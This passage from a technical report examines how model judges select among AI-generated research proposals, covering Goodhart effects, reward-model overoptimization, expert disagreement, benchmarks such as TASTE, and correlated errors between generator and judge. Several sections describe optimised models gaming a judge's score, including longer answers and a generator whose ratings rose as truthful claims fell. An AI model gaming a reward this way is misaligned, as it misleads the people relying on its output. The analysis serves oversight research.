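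Whether errors are independent of true value matters as much as whether they have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which every rating is unbiased and every error has a thin tail. True values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on proposals within 1 of the average, but no errors on the others. Nearly all very high ratings then belong to middling proposals. The paper says the expected true value of these highly rated proposals approaches the pool average as ratings rise. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1 above the average, because middling proposals near the upper edge reach a high rating most easily. With either limit, selecting for higher ratings eventually stops helping, at a true value that at least 16% of the pool exceeds.

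Choosing the top-rated proposal can be worse than picking one at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful, and show that the tail of the error distribution determines which occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a strong case by making large errors more likely for worthless candidates. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the candidates above it falls to zero, the lowest value possible in their example. The same could happen with a judge that rewards confident claims, if the worst proposals make the most extravagant claims.

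There is little evidence on whether real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which are language models trained to score a reply by how much people would like it. They looked at the distribution of scores over tens of thousands of texts, reasoning that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. Scores for a chat model's replies were roughly normally distributed. One reward model gave ambiguous results on random strings of text, and a search for texts that it would wrongly score very highly found only small gains. The researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and neither model was rating research proposals.

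### Best-of-n selection in Gao's experiments

The best-known measurements of over-selection are in OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper covers *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model (the generator, in this report's terms) writes n replies to the same prompt and a reward model (the judge) picks the one with the highest score.

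Having human raters measure the true value of so many replies would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. This model labelled which reply was better in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. A judge then picked the reply it rated best out of n, and the researchers looked up the gold score of that reply.

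The gold score rose with n, levelled off and then fell, while the judge's own score for its pick kept rising. The curve that fitted the gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the average gold score of the pick minus the average for unselected replies, and α and β are constants fitted for each judge. The quantity d measures how far selection shifts the replies from what the generator would normally write. It is 1.18 for 10 candidates, 1.90 for 100 and 2.43 for 1,000.

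Over these sizes, κ(n) is always about 1.3 times d, so under the normal model the gold score would be close to a straight line in d, with a slope of α and no β. Gao and colleagues derived the same formula as the normal model's, in which the fraction r of the lead is real, and pointed out that the gold score can never fall under it. They interpret the gap between α and the steeper slope of the judge's own scores as regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the β term, which regressional Goodhart can't explain, to extremal Goodhart. In other experiments, they had seen heavily optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

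The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and its position is very sensitive to β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (numbers chosen for illustration), the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and drops to 1.16 with 60,000. If β is 0.1, the peak moves to nearly 200 billion candidates, far more than any realistic pool. In the experiments, β fell steadily as the judges got larger. Judges that trained on more comparisons also did better, but those with fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same number of candidates.

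Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on data up to n = 1,000. They then tested it with n up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well, which makes overfitting unlikely. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the judge's own scores. The setup also leaves out any difference between the gold score, which itself comes from a model, and what people want.

Kwa and colleagues explain the drop differently. They prove that it cannot happen when errors have light tails and are independent of true value. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so they suspect that the errors depend on true value. Replies chosen for a large error may have features that people dislike. They also concede that OpenAI's reward models, which they could not test, may have had heavy-tailed errors. Dependent errors are compatible with extremal Goodhart, since a judge that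 fails on unusual replies makes errors that depend on the reply. The published curves alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

### Later work on the judge's training data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They model the candidates as independent draws from a normal distribution, and the judge's only information about them is the outcomes of M pairwise comparisons. Those comparisons cover at most 2M candidates, and the judge has no information about the rest, so its pick cannot on average be better than the best of those 2M. The average true value of its pick therefore grows at most like √(ln M), however many candidates the generator writes.

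To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the humans and trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each judge then chose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded its highest gold score across all pool sizes. For the smallest judge, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, too close to √(ln M) to distinguish the two using the smallest judge's data. For the larger judges, √(ln M) fit better. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the comparisons.

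Both curves imply steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the strength of selection should grow with the logarithm of the amount of training data. Weaker selection leaves value unused, and stronger selection risks lowering the true value.

This advice is hard to apply to research proposals. Laboratories usually prompt a general-purpose language model to rate them, and nobody has counted how many relevant comparisons that model has learned from. Nobody has measured a curve like Gao's for proposals either, because that would require gold scores for thousands of proposals, and those proposals have not been carried out. Even the simple normal formula needs an estimate of how large the judge's errors are compared with the real differences between proposals.

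## How much error there is in ratings of research proposals

The normal formula requires the judge's reliability r, which a laboratory cannot calculate without the true values. Researchers have instead compared ratings with the same person's later rating, another expert's opinion, or the papers that other scientists went on to publish.

### Rating the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a set of seven ideas in their own field, and a second set of seven about three weeks later. A language model wrote six of the ideas in each set. The seventh, a summary of a published paper by someone else, was the same in both sets, but the participants did not know it would be repeated.

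The two overall scores for the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.76). This measure is 1 if everyone gives the same score twice and around 0 if the second score is unrelated to the first. The typical error of a single rating was 1.6 points on a 0 to 10 scale. If a judge with errors of that size rated ten equally good proposals, the top rating would be about 2.4 points too high on average (1.54 × 1.6). Originality scores were about as repeatable as overall scores, but clarity scores were much less repeatable.

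The 0.59 is only a rough guide to r. Each scientist rated only one repeated idea, so a generous scientist who gives high scores twice looks consistent, which raises the figure even if the ratings don't separate good ideas from bad ones. But the repeated ideas all came from published and cited papers, so they probably differed less in merit than those in a typical AI-generated pool, which lowers the figure. The comparison also misses any mistake that a scientist makes both times.

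Despite the paper's title, the study is better evidence of noise than of drift. The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the weight scientists gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

The study also tested whether a language-model judge could learn to select better ideas. Each participant had a pool of 100 model-written ideas, from which the judge picked six for the first round. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the judge to match the scientists' first ratings and had it pick six again. The scientists rated the new picks 0.29 points higher, but they had also raised their scores for the unchanged idea. Subtracting each person's change on that idea left a difference of −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The adjusted judge may have found slightly better ideas, but the study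 could not detect an improvement.

### How often experts agree

Different experts agree with each other less than a single expert's consistency would suggest, as Baig and colleagues found when they built TASTE. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each of 45 such questions. Automated grading kept three per question, 135 in total. If the grading worked at all, it removed the weakest proposals before any expert saw them. The rest probably differed less in true value, which lowers the reliability of any judge.

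Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (something a full-time AI safety researcher might propose) and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

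| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussions, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues report a rise to 68%, but this came from combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence, which removed more than four-fifths of the comparisons. Discussion alone did not raise agreement across all the ratings. It did seem to raise agreement among the confident ratings, and by more than averaging the two partners' original scores did, which gave 57%.

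Baig and colleagues also used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A conversation can clear up such errors. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. A researcher with an unusual expectation would probably give the same rating next month, so asking them again wouldn't help. If researchers disagree about what matters, it is unclear what a proposal's true value is.

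Other studies find similar disagreement when the items resemble each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that paid participants with graduate degrees agreed on 58% of pairs of AI-written research reports. Experts agree more when the question is narrower. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), two annotators gave the same answer to 88% of yes-or-no questions about research plans. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* reports that experts disagreed strongly on fine-grained scores for product ideas but agreed more on a coarse selection. A laboratory may therefore do better to ask its experts which third of a pool is worth a closer look than to ask for a score out of ten.

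### How well models match the experts

The finished TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion and with strong confidence, had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The benchmark treats that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The other researchers' scores agreed with it 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert performance. They think this is slightly too low, because researchers use the five-point scale differently. But they used agreement in the same data to justify their filters, and the combination they kept had the highest agreement, so the figure may be somewhat too high. Without the four proposals that appear most often, agreement drops to about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers.

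Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released up to July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, at 41%. Chance alone could produce a spread like this. If 19 models guessed at random on 92 independent pairs, their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the best would score about 60% on average, the same as Fable 5. The actual scores average 52% and have a standard deviation of 5.0 points. This calculation is approximate because the pairs share proposals and the models answered the same questions. There is some other evidence that Fable 5 has real ability. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more computation per answer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately.

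Some of the models' errors follow a pattern. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by an average of up to 25 percentage points, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions to ignore this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications were based mainly on this, compared with 5% when the questions differed. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, hiding it raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points.

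This weakness matters for a laboratory choosing among a hundred possible answers to one research question, because every pair of proposals it compares shares that question. When the questions were visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs with different questions but only 31% of those with a shared one. Eighteen pairs are too few to conclude that it does worse than chance, but they provide no evidence that it can choose among answers to a single question.

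Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the experts' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty predicted the experts' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little to do with the models' own choices, which seem to depend on what sounds important.

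In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues used a model to write 40 proposals, picked the best two by hand and entered them in a real selection meeting for the fellowship. The selectors did not know that a model had written them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Two proposals are weak evidence, but they show that a proposal one group judges to be among the best of 40 can be average or worse in another group's judgment.

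### From pairwise accuracy to reliability

The normal model can turn accuracy on pairs into a value for r. Suppose a judge compares two proposals drawn at random from the pool. The judge picks the better one if the difference between the ratings has the same sign as the difference between the true values. Both differences follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and the correlation between them is √r. Two such variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so

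accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π

and, solving for r,

r = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

For example, a judge whose errors vary as much as the true values has an r of 0.5 and picks the better proposal in 75% of pairs. Fable 5's 60% accuracy corresponds to an r of about 0.10, and the experts' 77% to about 0.56. The table gives the results of the selection formulas for a pool of 100 candidates, in units of s, the standard deviation of the true values.

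| Accuracy on pairs | Reliability r | True value of the pick above the pool average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.02 | 0.4 | 15.6 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 77% | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The top-rated of 100 proposals would be worth 0.78s more than average with Fable 5's accuracy and 1.88s more with the experts' accuracy. The difference in how much the ratings overstate the top proposal's value would be larger than this difference in value. At 60% accuracy, Fable 5 is about as unreliable as the poorer judge in the previous section, whose errors were three times as large as the differences between proposals.

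These figures only illustrate how the quantities are related, because the formula assumes that accuracy is agreement with the truth, while TASTE measures agreement with one expert's opinion. If the two researchers being compared are equally unreliable, their ratings correlate at r instead of √r, and 77% agreement implies an r of 0.75. Errors in the labels also make a good model look worse than it is.

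Choosing clear-cut pairs has the opposite effect. Based on the published distribution of scores, only about a quarter of random pairs of scores in the TASTE data differ by two points or more. Under the normal model, a judge who is right on 60% of such pairs would be right on only about 55% of random pairs, which lowers r from 0.10 to 0.02. The experts' own agreement, for pairs with different questions, fell from 79% to 64% when Baig and colleagues lowered the minimum gap from two points to one. A laboratory with a pool of similar proposals should expect results closer to the lower figures.

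The benchmark also has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and r could be anything from 0 to 0.35. The safest reading is that a model's rating of a proposal like these contains little or possibly no information.

### Why some studies find better agreement

Several studies report much better agreement between models and people. *Chain of Ideas* (2024) reports 71% agreement for GPT-4o, and *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports 77% for a judge of likely citation impact and about 72% for a judge of originality, on 60 comparisons each. But the proposals in these studies differed more from one another. The *Chain of Ideas* comparisons included ideas from published papers, and the *Night Science* annotators compared a model's proposal with one from a real paper. Proposals from different sources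 are easier to tell apart than a hundred proposals by the same generator, so the judge's reliability is higher.

Even on similar tasks, agreement with experts depends on the choice of model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 50% of 100 samples, no better than chance, while a majority vote of three models agreed on 69%. Models were better at judging whether a plan met the stated requirements (78% to 84%) than whether it was clear how to carry it out (50% to 66%).

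Agreement with people can also be a misleading target. Si and colleagues warn that a model might agree with people as often as people agree with each other, yet rely on irrelevant features that happen to correlate with good ideas. A laboratory using such a model would replace the experts' random errors with consistent ones.

### Judges that approve flawed plans

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested a narrower skill, which is judging whether a planned experiment could answer its question. They took papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and had a model extract the hypothesis and experimental plan from each, leaving out the results. They labelled a proposal sound if reviewers had given the paper high soundness scores and unsound if the scores were low. They excluded papers with middling scores or disagreement among reviewers, which left 641 sound and 458 unsound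 proposals.

Ho and colleagues tested 12 models, which on average approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. If half of a laboratory's proposals were unsound, unsound proposals would make up 45% of those approved under the standard instructions and 35% under the strict ones.

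A judge that is equally generous to every proposal still ranks them correctly, but these models approved unsound proposals almost as often as sound ones, which limits how well their ratings can guide the choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best at telling the two apart under the standard instructions, approving 75% of the sound proposals and 35% of the unsound ones, but it approved none under the strict instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate with the strict instructions, so a laboratory can't assume that wording tuned for one model will suit another. Model judges are not always generous; those in the *Rubric Rewards* study were stricter than the human experts.

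Twelve machine-learning researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The paper's accuracy figures imply that they agreed with the conference reviewers on 260 of these, or 80%. The researchers approved 58% of the proposals that reviewers had found sound and 8% of those that reviewers had found unsound. The models approved 84% and 65% of the same two groups, respectively, so the researchers were much better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The researchers may have disagreed with the reviewers on some proposals because the reviewers had read the results.

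The models detected obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that did not fit the hypothesis, the number GPT-5.4 approved fell from 77 to 1. A model may therefore be useful for removing absurd proposals, even if its ranking of the rest has little value.

### Novelty ratings

Novelty seems to be especially hard for models to judge. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria reconstructed the research questions behind recent papers and had models write alternatives from the same background. Language-model judges consistently rated the model-written questions as highly novel, and favoured them even more strongly in direct comparisons with the papers' questions. Experts in the field preferred the papers' questions. This kind of error hurts selection more than random noise does because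 it raises the ratings of a whole class of candidates.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared ratings with later publications instead of relying on experts. A model, Llama 3.3, wrote 200 ideas on ten machine learning topics, half after reading papers published before June 2023 and half without reading any. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the two and a half years after that date for ones that closely resembled each idea. An idea's score depended on the citations and publication venue of its best match, and ideas without a match scored zero. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated every idea three times.

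The judge gave the two groups of ideas almost the same overall rating, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but the ideas based on earlier papers scored 2.5 times higher on later impact. Within that group, later impact had a correlation of −0.29 with the judge's novelty ratings, −0.22 with its predictions of impact, and +0.25 with its feasibility ratings. Its overall ratings were not significantly related to impact. None of the ratings predicted impact for the other 100 ideas.

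The negative correlation for novelty is weaker evidence than it looks. Jiang's score rewards ideas that resemble what people went on to publish, so a truly unusual idea gets zero even if it is good, as Jiang acknowledges. The search also compares topics more than methods, which favours ordinary ideas in crowded fields. And Llama 3.3's training data ran to December 2023, so the model could have learned from some of the papers it seemed to predict. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but they increase this risk. The lack of a correlation between overall ratings and impact is easier to accept, though it comes from a single judge model of modest size.

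Errors in rating single ideas can be hard to see in studies that report averages. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares two automated measures, one of methodological novelty and one of originality, on 2,708 ideas. Their correlation was 0.35 across single ideas. It was 0.79 across the average scores of 14 combinations of method and model, because averaging cancels much of the error in each rating. A judge can therefore be good at identifying which generator writes better proposals on average but poor at finding the best proposal from any one generator.

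## What correlated errors do, including errors the judge shares with the generator

The formulas so far assume that candidates are drawn independently and that their rating errors are independent. AI-generated pools often break both assumptions. If all the proposals rest on one doubtful premise, the shared error doesn't change their ranking. If many are rewordings of each other, the pool is smaller than it looks. If the model that rates the proposals has the same blind spots as the model that wrote them, overrated proposals rise to the top.

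### An error that every candidate shares

Competing estimates often share an input, as Smith and Winkler note in a passage that Ben-Haim reprints. Strategies for developing one product may all depend on the same estimated probability of technical success, and plans for one oil field on the same estimate of the oil in the ground. Similarly, the Robin system proposed all 30 of its drugs because they might help cells clear debris. If clearing debris matters less in patients than the system assumed, every drug is worth less than it seemed.

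In Smith and Winkler's example, two alternatives are equally good, and each rating is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say one point. If the errors are independent, at least one rating is too high 75% of the time, and the top rating is too high by half a point on average. If the two errors are always the same, the top rating is too high only 50% of the time, and the average overstatement is zero. If the errors are perfectly negatively correlated, so that one rating is too high whenever the other is too low, the top rating is always one point too high.

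The same reasoning works for a pool of n equally good proposals. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors on any two of them. Each error then consists of a shared part with variance ρe² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)e². The shared part moves all the ratings up or down together, so it has no influence on which one comes first, and it averages zero over many pools. Only the individual parts compete:

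overstatement = e · √(1 − ρ) · κ(n)

If the proposals differ in value, the individual variance (1 − ρ)e² replaces e² in the normal formulas. In the earlier example of 100 proposals with s and e both 1, independent errors led to a pick worth 1.77 more than the average proposal, with its value overstated by 1.77. With ρ at 0.5, the pick is worth 2.05 more than average and its value is overstated by 1.02. For the same total error, a judge chooses better when its errors are mostly shared across the pool.

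Hu and Tang measured this shared error in their loops, which score four rewrites of a model's instructions against the current version on the same questions. If the current version happens to do badly on those questions, all four rewrites look better than they are. The shared fraction of the error variance, ρ, was between 0.40 and 0.56. If the rewrites are equally good, that reduces the expected overstatement of the winner's score by 23% to 34% compared with independent errors of the same variance.

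A shared error still misleads a laboratory that compares the pool with something outside it. In Hu and Tang's loops, bad luck in the current version's score doesn't affect which rewrite ranks first, but it makes the loop more likely to replace that version with a rewrite that is no better. A laboratory might also run the same judge on ten research questions and fund the top-rated proposal overall. If the proposals are all equally good and the errors are identical within each question, choosing within a question adds no overstatement. But the winner across the ten questions is overrated by 1.54e on average, because the laboratory has picked the question that the judge overrated most.

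Tournaments like Robin's hide this problem. The Bradley–Terry–Luce strengths depend only on which candidate wins each pair, so an error that raises every candidate equally cancels out. The strengths also don't show whether even the best candidate is worth testing.

A shared error cancels only if it changes every rating by the same amount, and errors with a shared cause may not. Suppose proposal A would pay 10 if the technology works and costs 3, while proposal B would pay 6 and costs 1.5. A judge who puts the probability of success at 0.5 rates A at 2 and B at 1.5. If the real probability is 0.3, A is worth nothing and B is worth 0.3. The same overestimate raised A's rating by 2 and B's by only 1.2, which reversed their order.

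A judge can also seem better at choosing among candidates than it is because it correctly scores something they all share. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a model choose among four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all replies, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help with choosing a reply.

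In the normal model, a perfect judge's pick exceeds the pool average by s·κ(n) and a real judge's pick by s·√r·κ(n). The real judge therefore captures a fraction √r of the possible gain, and √r is the correlation between ratings and true values within the pool. The overall correlation would suggest that the judge captures 47% of the possible gain, and the within-prompt correlation 27%. The judge actually captured 21.0%. A laboratory should test its judge on proposals that answer the same question. The best model in TASTE also did much worse on such proposals.

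### Candidates that resemble one another

Similar proposals tend to get similar errors, so a pool of them has fewer independent chances of a lucky error that raises the top rating. The *effective number of candidates* is the number of independent candidates that would give the same selection effect. For equally good proposals, it is the n* that satisfies κ(n*) = √(1 − ρ)·κ(n). The table gives n* for two pool sizes, along with the overstatement in units of e.

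| Correlation ρ | Overstatement, 100 candidates | Effective number | Overstatement, 1,000 candidates | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 | 41 | 2.81 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 16 | 2.29 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 6 | 1.62 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 3 | 1.02 | 4 |

At a correlation of 0.9, writing 1,000 proposals instead of 100 raises the effective number from about three to about four. Similarly, only about 200 of the Stanford ideation agent's 4,000 ideas per topic remained after repeats were filtered out. Using κ(4,000) instead of κ(200) for that pool would make the correction for overstatement about a third too large.

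Near-duplicates also have similar true values, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. The effect on the overstatement depends on whether the judge makes the same error on each copy. With 100 proposals and s and e both 1, if both the true values and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the pick is worth 0.56 more than the pool average and its rating overstates its value by 0.56. Both figures are smaller than they would be with no correlation. If the true values have a correlation of 0.9 but the errors are independent, the pick is worth only 0.24 more than average and its rating overstates its value by 2.39.

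Errors on near-duplicate proposals are plausibly independent when the judge's answers vary at random or when each copy is tested in its own small experiment. The laboratory then rates nearly the same proposal a hundred times and keeps the luckiest rating. Grouping the copies and averaging their ratings would work better, because the random errors tend to cancel.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimates the effective number for real pools of prompts. Two small language models used each prompt to classify short texts in three standard tasks, and the prompt with the highest score on a small test set was selected. Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Correcting the winner's score as if all the prompts were independent lowered it so much that the result was worse than with no correction.

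The direction of this result is believable, but the exact numbers are doubtful. The preprint reports that, with 100 prompts and 100 test questions, the winner's score was too high by up to 8.8 percentage points. A score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the bias was at least 1.76 standard deviations. It would take about 16 independent candidates to produce a bias that large.

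The choice of formula may explain part of the gap. One of the two estimators is a participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a set of correlated scores varies in. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the usual formula gives n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²). For 105 candidates, a ratio of 3.5 implies a correlation of 0.53, and at that correlation the 105 candidates produce about the same selection effect as 15 independent ones. But the other estimator, which works backwards from the observed bias, gave a similar range, so the formula may not be the whole explanation.

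The preprint also reports that prompts written by a language model were the least diverse, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Their effective number was 1.7% to 4.1% of their actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases of existing ones. Differences in group size alone could produce such a gap, because the participation ratio levels off as a group grows. At a correlation of 0.53, a group of 10 prompts would have an effective number of 28% of its size and a group of 80 only 4%. The comparison is fair only if the groups were about the same size.

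Prompts scored on the same test questions also have more in common than research proposals do, so the preprint's figures don't transfer directly to proposals. But Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, found that a hypothesis generator repeated claims across separate runs, which made their results much less certain than the number of runs suggested.

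### When the generator writes what the judge overrates

Shared premises and near-duplicates both reduce the overstatement, or at least leave it alone, when the judge's errors follow them. A blind spot that the generator and judge have in common works the other way. Suppose the judge overrates some feature, such as how important a proposal sounds, which seemed to drive the models' choices in TASTE. Write f for the amount of this feature in a proposal and b for the number of undeserved points the judge gives per unit:

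rating = true value + b·f + random error

If the generator puts the same amount of the feature into every proposal, the error b·f is the same for all of them. It doesn't change their order, but it makes the whole pool look better than proposals from other sources. This may be why judges in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues favoured model-written research questions more than experts did.

If the amount of the feature varies between proposals, choosing the top-rated one also selects for the feature. Suppose there are 100 proposals, and the true values, the random errors and the error from the feature, b·f, are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. The top rating is 4.34 above average, and each of the three parts contributes 1.45, so the chosen proposal is worth only 1.45 more than average. Averaging many ratings by the same judge would remove only the random error. The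 chosen proposal would then be worth 1.77 more than average, but its rating would still be 1.77 too high.

The pick can be worse than a random proposal if the feature tends to come with low value, as with the extravagant claims discussed earlier. Suppose b·f has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with true value, while true values and random errors each still have a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated of 100 proposals is then 0.26 worse than average, and the top-rated of 1,000 is 0.34 worse. Selection does harm when the standard deviation of b·f, multiplied by the strength of the negative correlation, exceeds s. Yang and Shi saw a similar effect when they tuned an idea generator to score higher with a model judge. Its ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%.

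Many generators also review their own drafts before showing them to anyone. If a generator discards the drafts the judge would reject, the judge's review will remove few more. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts, rates them as the judge would and shows the laboratory the 100 it rates highest. If s is 1, b·f has a standard deviation of 1 and we ignore random error, the average rating of those 100 is 2.48 above that of all the drafts, but their average worth is only 1.24 higher. The rest of the increase in rating comes from the error the generator shares with the judge.

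The judge's ratings also correlate much less with true value on these 100 proposals than on the original drafts (0.38 versus 0.71), because the screening removed most of the variation in the ratings but much less of the variation in true value. A judge whose errors were the same size but unrelated to the generator's would have a correlation of about 0.61 on the same proposals. The automated grading that screened the TASTE proposals may have put the models at a disadvantage in this way.

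Screening also hides the real number of candidates. The top-rated of the 100 proposals is also the top-rated of all 1,000 drafts, so its rating is too high by 2.29. A laboratory that counted only the 100 it saw would expect an excess of 1.77. Near-duplicates make the effective number of candidates smaller than the number visible, but screening by the judge's own taste can make it larger.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

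Using a judge from a different company helps avoid shared blind spots only if the two companies' models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models make the same errors, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

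When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, since each question has three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Based on Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match on about 74% of their joint errors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, matched on 99.9% of their joint errors.

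Two models that have little else in common can choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models appear to share errors, especially the better models, because they would agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. So the figures don't show that the models reason alike. For a laboratory that wants a second opinion, the cause matters less than the fact that a second accurate model often confirms the first one's mistake.

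The third part of the study is closer to rating proposals. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. For two typical models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation must come from errors in the human ratings, because if the person rated a résumé too harshly, both models would appear to have overrated it.

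Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company to grade other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. They often overrated models from their own company the most. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves, so a judge may underrate a research proposal better than any it could write.

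Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges favour models that resemble them. Accurate models often agree even if they are unrelated. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore measured similarity as the agreement beyond this chance level, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical answers. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give each option.

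Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. The average correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking was 0.84. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, because more similar models might be more accurate, and the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

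Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. All the judges in their experiment date from 2024, and neither study used research proposals. On questions with right answers, a judge can rely on its own knowledge, and where that knowledge is wrong, it will approve answers that make the same mistake. Judging proposals depends more on taste. The evidence from TASTE on what models find important suggests that models share taste too, but nobody has measured this as carefully as shared mistakes.

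### Why a panel of judges helps less than its size suggests

A laboratory that distrusts a single judge can average the ratings of several. Suppose k judges have equally large errors, and the errors of any two judges on the same proposal have a correlation of ρ. (In the overstatement formula, ρ compared one judge's errors on two proposals.) Averaging divides the individual part of the variance by k but leaves the shared part as it was:

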